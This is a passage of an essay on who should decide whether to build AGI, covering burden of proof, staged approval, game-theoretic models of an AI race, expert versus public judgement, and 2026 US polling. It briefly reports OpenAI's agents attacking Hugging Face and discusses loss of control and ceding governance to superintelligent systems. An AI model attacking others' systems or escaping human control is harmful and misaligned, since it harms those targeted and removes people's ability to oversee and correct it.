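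Who bears the burden of proof matters more for AGI than for most technologies. Good evidence usually settles a case no matter who has to produce it, but the evidence about AGI is likely to stay inconclusive for years, and until that changes, whichever side bears the burden will lose. Requiring developers to prove that AGI is safe would come close to banning it, while requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous would come close to permitting it outright. Whoever sets the rule must therefore say how much proof would be enough.

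### What it would mean to settle the question

David Collingridge described a dilemma, now named after him, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, which he studied, is an example. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s, and refineries and engines came to rely on it long before governments accepted the evidence of harm. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

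The dilemma weakens the case for requiring proof of AGI's effects before building it, because nobody can have that proof until AGI exists. It also weakens the case for building AGI first and regulating it later, because society may be unable to change course by then. If AI systems do most of the work of improving their successors, the time between learning about a problem and losing the ability to fix it could shrink from decades to months.

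Much of the disagreement about prior authorisation comes from different ideas of what it means to settle whether AGI would benefit people. Some might mean certainty, a standard no large decision has ever met. A society that insisted on it would in effect be choosing a permanent ban. The Statement's first condition is milder, since scientists can agree broadly without being certain, but a strict reader could take it to require something close to certainty.

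Somebody else might mean **a reasonable collective decision on present evidence**. Governments make such decisions when they join currency unions or sign peace treaties, knowing they may be wrong. Such a decision would satisfy Lazar and Pascal, who complain that nobody with authority has chosen, and it could happen within a year or two if a legislature took up the question. But people would decide only once, when they knew least, and a yes might be impossible to reverse.

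The remaining possibility is **permission in stages**, which is how regulators treat new medicines. A company tests a drug on a few dozen healthy people, then on hundreds of patients, then on thousands, and needs approval to continue at each step. For AGI, a public body might first permit training up to a certain level of capability, then testing in isolation, then use by a few hospitals or laboratories, and only then general sale. The rules would state in advance which results would stop the process. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the Statement, seems to have something like this in mind. He describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

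Staged permission suits Collingridge's dilemma best, because each step produces information while development is still fairly easy to stop. But an AI system may develop a dangerous ability during a step that was supposed to be harmless, and tests can miss risks that are serious but not enormous, as Bostrom's model showed. With every stage, the company has also spent more money, hired more people and signed up more customers. A refusal that would have been routine at the start therefore becomes a political crisis near the end, and a regulator that had approved the earlier stages would find it very hard to refuse.

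A scheme like this would answer the argument from authority only if its first stage included the decision whether to aim for AGI at all. Otherwise, the public would be approving steps toward a goal the companies had chosen. *Say No To Reckless AI* partly meets this condition by calling for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control.

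### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

Even people who accept these arguments may think that one country would be unwise to act on them alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Shortly after the Statement appeared, the institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

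The objection usually assumes that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Several writers think the race is closer to a stag hunt. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), retells the Rousseau parable that gave the game its name. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects the others to leave.

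The table shows how small the difference between the games can be. A higher number means a better result for that country, and only the order of the numbers in each column matters.

| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races and the other pauses | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

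In the middle column, a country whose rival pauses gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, so it races. In the right-hand column, pausing gets it 5 instead of 3, so it pauses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same change, raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation lowers the risk of catastrophe and may lower the risk of war.

A stag hunt can still end badly. If its rival races, a country gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing, so two countries that distrust each other will both race, and neither will have a reason to stop. If we now treat these numbers as amounts, a country should pause when it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above one half. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough that the country that kept its word got 1.5 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to one third. Verification can therefore help a lot even if it is imperfect.

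Which game the countries are playing depends on facts about the technology and on how much leaders fear it. Roussel and colleagues build a model in which a state gets 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. Both sides lose C if control is lost, and they assume a race carries a 15% risk of that.

A simplified version of the model gives a formula. Let the two states be equally matched, let a state that races always beat one that pauses, and let p be the risk of losing control in a race. If both pause, no catastrophe occurs and each wins half the time, which is worth 1 − W/2 on average. A state that races against a pausing rival gets (1 − p) − pC. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

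p × (1 + C) > W/2.

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below that level and a stag hunt above it. The next table gives the value that C must exceed for restraint to be stable.

| Risk of losing control in a race | Winner takes everything (W = 1) | Loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 6 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

When W is 1, C is how much worse extinction would be than complete defeat, divided by how much better victory would be than defeat. A president who thought extinction no worse than defeat (C = 0) would race at any risk below 50%. One who thought the gap between extinction and defeat was ten times the gap between defeat and victory (C = 10) would hold back even at a risk of 5%, provided the rival did too. The risk and the size of the winner's advantage matter as much as anyone's character, and both are partly questions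 for research.

The full model has two further outcomes, because it allows one state to be ahead and both to be unsure what superintelligence requires. In one, leaders fear a catastrophe enough that each state pauses whatever the other does. In the other, called "subversion", the leading state can risk pausing, but the state behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake. This is the most serious form of the American worry about China, and trust alone would not remove it. The weaker state would need to receive a share of the benefits or face a credible threat of consequences if it cheated. Roussel and colleagues also find that a race is most likely when the two sides are nearly level, and that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes restraint easier.

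The paper's figure of 15% is a loose reading of surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Much of the evidence for its claim that leaders increasingly see loss of control as damaging comes from open letters and opinion polls. The perceptions of the governments in Washington and Beijing matter most, and Trump's reply to Amodei in September suggests that he puts the winner's advantage close to W = 1. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the institute that published the Statement.

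*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) answers the objection by working from its premise. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, China and Russia would have strong reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, since they could not defend themselves afterwards. A machine strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be an extreme danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people who commanded it would have more power at home than any democracy could check. If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, coming second would be tolerable and the main reason to race would disappear.

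This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a crash programme, but a government might want the lead for ordinary economic reasons, which Katzke and Futerman set aside. They are also optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms control has worked before. But the frontier labs are pursuing superintelligence through the same general models they sell to businesses, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from a commercial one.

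A race also directly undermines prior authorisation. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state trying to win would have to work quickly and in secret, and therefore without public input. A country that raced to protect democracy from a rival would have to leave its own citizens out of the most important decision it faced.

Landemore and Tang say that American companies cite the race with China whenever somebody proposes binding rules for them. An agreement between the two governments would remove that excuse. They think it would need checks that both governments trust, and that the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will not be enough. The labs choose those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports could hardly reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

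Other countries have started to ask for such checks. Twenty-two political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Kenya, called on 21 September 2026 for mandatory testing before deployment and common standards for frontier AI. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports, they also asked United Nations members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

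## Should experts or ordinary people judge what is good for the public?

Whoever negotiates those thresholds will have to judge how dangerous an AI system is and how much danger its benefits justify. An expert on the danger may have no special knowledge of how much of it is acceptable. Whether people can control AGI is a technical question, and who would gain from it is a forecast about society, but which outcome is good and how much risk it justifies are questions of value.

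Bostrom's calculation needs a technical estimate of the chance that launching AGI kills everyone. It also needs an average length of life afterwards, which depends partly on who receives treatment. Counting only people alive now is a value judgement, which no experiment could prove wrong.

A senior job isn't enough to make someone an expert. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust professional intuition, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The subject must be regular enough for people to learn its patterns, and they must get clear and fairly quick feedback on their judgements. Chess players and firefighters usually have both, but stock pickers work in a field too irregular to learn, however confident they feel.

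### What AI researchers know about control

By this test, AI researchers are experts on existing systems. An engineer who believes a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack can check the same afternoon. Nobody has had comparable feedback about controlling a system far more capable than its makers, so researchers must extrapolate, and they reach very different conclusions.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock saw eminent analysts disagree so deeply about the Cold War that he began to wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics. On average, their forecasts were little better than chance and worse than those of simple statistical rules.

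He is now part of a team that asks the same kind of question about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

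The professions did not differ systematically, so the disagreement is within each one. A government would face this disagreement whether it consulted economists or computer scientists, and it could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing which individuals to ask.

Most of the panel also rejected the lab leaders' predictions of human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. The definition of AGI may explain part of the difference from the lab leaders' dates, since it required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. While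 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, only 42% of the public did. More than four in ten experts therefore did not endorse the labs' central claim that AI will be beneficial, even for the country where most of the labs are.

The lab leaders may still be right about speed. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Some experts also believe that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors so much that capabilities explode, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. People inside the labs see models before they are released,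 but they also have shares to sell and staff to recruit, and both are easier if AGI seems close.

Estimates of catastrophe vary even more. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a tournament in which AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated at length but hardly changed their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

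Some critics think that such numbers should not guide policy at all. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method produces them, unlike most forecasts that officials use. The article supports forecasting in general, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-writes the newsletter, advises the panel. The objection is partly about legitimacy, because an official who restricts people's freedom based on a probability owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to an official who lets the labs continue because somebody told her that the risk was 0.38%. She still has to decide without a reliable number, and the evidence does not justify treating the risk as zero.

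### Forecasts of who would gain

Economists have better data than AI safety researchers, but not about the effects of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, among others. In one of its scenarios for 2030, AI can match a competent chief executive at running companies and outperform every software engineer. If that happened, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year by 2050, instead of 2.5%. The median economist also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, and the richest tenth to own 80% of the country's wealth.

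These are modest changes for a world where machines can do a chief executive's job. The economists reasoned largely from precedent. Electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, and no rich country has sustained growth of 10% a year. Those precedents are of little use if AGI can replace the people who would otherwise slow its spread. The economists seem aware of this, since their 80% ranges for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

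The institute's panel of AI experts was similarly unsure that the gains would reach poor countries. The median expert thought rapid progress would more than double growth in advanced economies by 2050 but leave growth in developing ones near 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring factories back to rich countries. Economists have the expertise to explain how that might happen and which policies might prevent it, but they have no record of correct predictions about economies with AGI, because no such economy has existed.

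### Who knows what a good life is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. But experts expected the world's average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only from 5.44 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. If these forecasts were reliable, people would be richer and live longer, but would rate their lives about as they do now. Whether AGI would have benefited them depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main theories of this.

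Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Each person knows best how she feels today, but people often misjudge how they will feel later. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people usually overestimate how long a success or a setback will affect them. A psychologist with good data might therefore predict better than a voter how life with AGI would feel, which is what matters if hedonism is true.

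On the preference view, people's lives go well when they get what they would want if they were well informed. Each person has evidence about this that experts can get only by asking. Whether ten extra years would be good for a retired teacher depends on whether her friends would live too, what she would do all day, and how much she minds relying on machines. Experts still matter because they can correct false beliefs behind her preferences, though they can't tell her what to want. For example, she may want the extra years only because an advertisement promised that she would spend them in good health.

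Economists often measure preferences by asking how much money someone would need to give a thing up. The panel expected American chatbot users to require about $450 to go a month without AI in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Such sums can mislead. In a study of TikTok by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), student users wanted an average of $59 to leave the app for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for all students, including themselves, to leave. An office worker might demand a lot of money to give up her AI system because her colleagues have one, yet prefer that nobody in the office had one, which would take a collective decision.

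Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them, so others may know better than they do what is good for them. A man who replaced his friends with an AI companion and was content would still be missing something, and his sister might see it before he did. About two-thirds of both the experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which an objective-list theorist would count as a serious loss even if nobody complained. But someone still has to decide what goes on the list and how to weigh, for example, friendship against a longer life. Colonial officials who took children from their families to educate them also believed they knew what was good for the children.

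On the preference view, ordinary people have an advantage over experts in judging what is good for them, but AGI reduces it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a first child, change people so much that they can't know beforehand what the result will be like for them or what they will want afterwards. Living for several centuries among machines that outperform everyone at everything would change people that much. A retired teacher knows a great deal about what she values now but very little about what she would value at 300. A philosopher or a lab director knows no more than she does about her future values, and much less about her current ones.

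### Are there moral experts?

Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that philosophers are better placed than most people to reach sound moral conclusions. Many philosophers of the time believed, as C. D. Broad had bluntly said, that they had no special information about right and wrong. Singer replied that moral problems take more than information. He said philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand concepts such as rights and fairness, and can think about moral problems full-time, while most people have other work to do. He thought it would be surprising if none of this helped.

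David Archard replied in "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts" (2011). He rejected several popular objections, including the one that philosophers can't be experts because they disagree. His own objection was that philosophers have no separate store of moral knowledge, because they test their theories against common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. If a theory implies that killing one healthy person for his organs is fine, philosophers usually take that as a reason to doubt the theory. Archard allowed that they may be better at working out a complete and consistent set of judgements, but he thought that people should still not defer to them, for the sake of autonomy and democracy.

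The dispute over Bostrom's paper illustrates the case for both experts and ordinary people. It took a trained philosopher to show how much risk would be justified if only people alive now counted, and few voters would have found the formula themselves. But when Häggström attacked the result, he appealed to what an average person would accept.

Archard's argument has a limit, because common-sense morality once accepted slavery, and changing it took arguments as well as campaigns. Singer's case is weakened by an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the answers of philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as everyone else's. Philosophers can help the public see what follows from a view about AGI, but they haven't shown that they are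 better at choosing between views.

### The case for giving the knowledgeable more power

Epistocracy gives more political power to people with more knowledge. John Stuart Mill suggested a mild version in an 1859 pamphlet, with one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer, a doctor or a clergyman. On that scale, an engineer at a frontier lab might have six votes on AGI and a warehouse worker one. Mill thought everyone with a basic education should have a voice, but not an equal one. He also wanted to let poor people earn extra votes by examination, and to prevent the educated from having enough votes to pass laws in their own favour.

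Jason Brennan makes the modern case in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to a jury that ignores the evidence or doesn't understand it. Brennan thinks that just as a defendant has a right not to be jailed on such a jury's verdict, citizens have a right not to live under high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently or in bad faith. One of his proposals would let everyone vote but adjust the result. Citizens would state their preferences, take a test of basic political knowledge and give their income, sex and other demographic details. Statisticians would then estimate what the public would have chosen if everyone had scored full marks. If 70% of nurses wanted to pause AGI, but only 60% of nurses with full marks did, nurses would be counted as 60% in favour.

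AGI suits Brennan's argument better than most decisions do, since the stakes are enormous and most voters know little about the technology. But a test of voters' competence would be hard to write, because the vote would depend on questions with no agreed answers, such as when AGI will arrive and whether its makers can control it. Brennan's principle also counts against the present arrangement. If high-stakes decisions need competent people acting in good faith, company leaders are not ideal judges, because their large shareholdings could bias them.

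In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this gives them a right to do so. He replies to anyone who claims otherwise, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian who knows what her neighbour should eat still has no right to control his diet. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and that they will reasonably disagree about who knows best.

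He also worries, on practical grounds, that educated voters may share a bias that no test detects, even if each of them judges better individually. People who know most about frontier AI are unusually likely to work in the industry, to own part of it, and to have chosen it because they find the technology exciting. Weighting votes by knowledge would therefore give extra influence to people with these interests and this enthusiasm. Brennan's statistical method could correct for voters' income and sex, but it couldn't easily correct for their enthusiasm about AI.

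Brennan replies to Estlund that he is claiming only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. This argument works against voters who make no effort to learn. It is weaker when a voter knows what she stands to lose from AGI but not how a model is trained, because she is incompetent on only part of the question.

### Whether large groups judge better

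The Marquis de Condorcet gave democrats a mathematical answer in 1785. Suppose that a group must choose between two options, that one of them is correct, and that each member votes independently with the same chance p of being right. If there are n voters, an odd number, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k above n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

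A larger group can therefore make up for lower individual ability. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority in 92% of cases, which is more often than the 101 citizens but less often than the 1,001. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of the 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that chance further.

Independence matters as much as ability. If 20 of the 101 voters copy one commentator, who is also right 55% of the time, the majority's chance of being right falls from 84% to 59%. If 50 copy him, the majority is right no more often than he is. Voters who get their opinion of AGI from the same few news channels or chatbots are much closer to this case than to Condorcet's, and experts copy one another too.

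On the speed of AI, the public may well be in the 45% group. Most of its forecasts are for slower progress than experts predict, and the experts may themselves be underestimating the speed. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The theorem also requires a correct answer, and it isn't clear that there is one to the question of whether AGI would be worth the risk. If there is, and it depends on what people value, each voter probably has a better than even chance of being right about her own case.

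The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who wrote with Audrey Tang about pacing AI, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large groups are helped in solving problems by having members who think in different ways, even when no single member is especially able. For example, a nurse would ask what happens when the night nurse has six alarms sounding at once, a question that a panel of engineers might never raise even if they designed a medical AI well.

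Landemore relies partly on a theorem and a simulation by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In the simulation, problem-solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved forward whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. When a solver got stuck, a teammate with other step sizes took over from there. Teams of randomly chosen solvers beat teams of the best individuals, because the best tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

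The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that the theorem behind this is close to trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the population can improve on it. A large enough random team will contain all of those people, so it always finds the best solution. The team of the "best" consists of copies of one person, who sometimes gets stuck, so the comparison has little bearing on voters and experts. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation with less random values, so that a high value was a sign of others nearby. This is more like a field in which people can learn something, and the teams of the best often won.

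Another assumption matters more for AGI, which is that all the solvers agree on which solutions are better. A patient who wants a cure at almost any risk and a father who wants his children to grow up don't agree on that. Landemore's nurse improves the design of a product once people agree on what it is for, which is a good reason to include her, but diversity doesn't settle what a divided public should want.

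### Can citizens set the aims and experts choose the means?

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later work that citizens should choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens don't need to understand how a chip works to say they would accept slower growth for a lower risk of disaster. In a later essay, he lets experts rule out any policy that depends on a theory no serious expert supports. He admits that citizens can't check the experts' work directly, so he relies on people who partly understand each other's fields, such as an MP's science adviser, and on rival parties that hire their own experts.

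Philip Kitcher, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), applies a similar idea to research itself. He calls science well ordered if it pursues the questions that representative citizens would choose after experts had explained what was possible and the citizens had listened to one another's needs. He distinguishes this from vulgar democracy, his term for a vote on whatever people want before such discussion. He offers well-ordered science as a standard for judging research and doesn't claim that a real meeting could fully meet it. The same standard could naturally apply to the decision to pursue AGI at all.

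Both proposals give citizens the part of the decision they have the most evidence about. This is difficult because facts and values don't separate neatly, even in definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss "Levels of AGI", a scheme by Google DeepMind researchers meant to provide a neutral common language for measuring progress. The scheme leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, though they are no harder to measure than mental ones. It also requires tasks that people value for more than money, although those are harder to measure. These choices may be sensible, but they are value judgments, so if a treaty adopted such a scale, experts would have settled part of what citizens were supposed to decide.

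Engineers who say a system is safe have made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing, about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose they test a system 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. They can then be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. That might be good enough for software that drafts letters but unacceptable for software that controls a power grid. To be equally sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists can't say how much evidence is enough without considering how bad a mistake would be, which is why we check medicines for poison more strictly than belt buckles for defects.

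Expert opinion on economic policy also mixes knowledge and values. The economists in the institute's survey expected a universal basic income to reduce labour force participation by two percentage points, and only 37.4% of them supported it. Their forecast may be right, but whether it is bad for fewer people to work depends on who stops and why. A man who leaves a job he hates to look after his father is doing what the policy is meant to allow. The gap between economists and the public was much wider on a government job guarantee, which 57.1% of the public supported but only 13.7% of economists did. The economists may know that such schemes work badly, or they may care less than other people about the dignity of having a job. We can't tell which from the percentages, and a politician who simply followed the economists would adopt their values along with their knowledge.

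The division of labour is still useful, but citizens and experts have to go back and forth instead of each doing their part once. Citizens would say which failures they fear most and how sure they want to be. Experts would report how much delay that would cause and whether any test could provide that certainty, and citizens might then change their minds. Citizens also need to raise their questions before experts look for answers, but at present the labs choose most of the questions. In The Conversation, social scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison quote Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, who warns that good science can't produce the right answers for society if nobody has asked the questions people care about.

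Christiano's filter needs the most revision. It works when experts agree enough to rule something out, as they do about perpetual motion machines. But expert opinion on AGI is as scattered as the panel's, so the filter would let through almost every policy, from a ban to a crash programme. Citizens would then have to choose between rival experts, which the division of labour was meant to spare them.

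### Could AI systems judge instead?

If experts can't agree and voters lack the facts, an AI system might seem a better judge than either, and in forecasting this is now plausible. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest run by a forecasting website, on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In a separate Metaculus contest, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck, although four of the professionals individually beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

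The contests mostly cover events that happen within months, so everyone soon learns who was right. A decision about AGI needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if society builds it and if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the tasks on which AI forecasters are still unproven. They're also unusually hard to check. If a country builds AGI, nobody will find out what would have happened without it, so half of the forecast can't be scored. An AI could be the world's best forecaster of elections without having any record on conditional forecasts about AGI.

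AI couldn't avoid the disputes over value either. A model's judgement about how much risk people should run reflects its training, and the company that trained it usually has a stake in the answer. Asking more copies wouldn't help, because in Condorcet's terms a million copies of one model are much closer to one voter than to a million. A more promising idea is to have AI estimate what each citizen would want if she were informed, which would be a more detailed version of Brennan's statistical method. That could be a useful check on a real vote, but Estlund's objection would apply again if it replaced the vote, because correctly guessing what a citizen would have chosen doesn't mean she chose it.

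Lazar and Pascal fear that officials will gradually hand their decisions to AGI, and they don't think using some AGIs to control others would be an adequate answer. They think AGI can be safe for democracy only if institutions run by people are able to control it and are actually expected to do so. They accept that some people might sincerely prefer efficient and impartial rule by machines, but they want that debate to happen openly, before the habit of deferring to AGI has settled it.

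In November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, called this view a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone who holds it thinks it a good thing. In a reply on 25 November, reproduced by NDTV Profit, Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared it to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since antiquity that autocrats decide better and faster. Even if they were right, he said, that would not justify giving up self-government. His argument is very close to Estlund's, and it applies to rule by AI experts as well as to rule by AI.

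Amodei separates governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on automation is mixed, and he expects society, governments, companies and individual consumers each to make some of the decisions. The distinction is clear for a car but much less clear for a system that decides which benefit claims look fraudulent, which prisoners to release early or which new drugs a regulator should examine first. These are specific tasks that a machine might do faster and more accurately than an official, but they are also uses of public power over people who may want a person to answer for the decision. A government that rejects rule by AI in principle could still end up with it by automating such tasks one after another.

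## What do people say when they are asked?

At least six American pollsters asked people about AI in September and October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slower pace. Each found that most people were uneasy. It is harder to say how many people want any particular course of action, because the percentages vary widely depending on the question, and few of the questions were about AGI.

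### How many want AI to slow down

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

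Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what AI companies should do, from stopping work on powerful systems to speeding up. In the table below, the dates and sample come from 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, and the shares for the last two options come from elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad.

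Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 survey by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Another 2023 survey, described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, let people say they were uncertain.

| Poll | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
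| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Slowing down good 55%, bad 13%, unsure or no answer 32% |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, August 2023 | 1,001 Americans | Slow down 72%, speed up 8% |
| AIMS, 2023 | US adults | Too fast about 49%, fine 30%, too slow 2.5%, uncertain 19% |

In polls taken within about ten days of each other in September 2026, 55% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos sample and 77% in the Quinnipiac sample wanted AI to slow down or stop. With samples of this size, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Quinnipiac's first two options included a reason, to allow time for evaluating safety, and giving a reason makes an option easier to choose. A third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample gave no opinion. The 2023 surveys differ in much the same way.

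However the question is worded, very few people want AI to go faster. September's result was not only a reaction to the summer's incidents. Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, 71% of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, according to an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but would rather slow AI development than stop it. The findings come from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September.

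### Good for me, bad for society

Between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society and for them personally. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said it was bad for society and 42% said it was good, while 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

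As few as 8% of Americans may think AI is good for them but not for society. That would be the share if everyone who called AI good for society also called it good for themselves. Strong feelings about AI's personal effects are mostly negative, with 15% calling it extremely bad for them personally and 3% extremely good.

The even split is also partly due to the lack of a middle answer. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported a poll of 1,001 registered voters that included the option of saying AI made no difference to their personal lives. This was the most common answer, at 43%, while 30% said AI hurt and 26% said it helped. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's "day-to-day lives", while 34% expected more good than harm.

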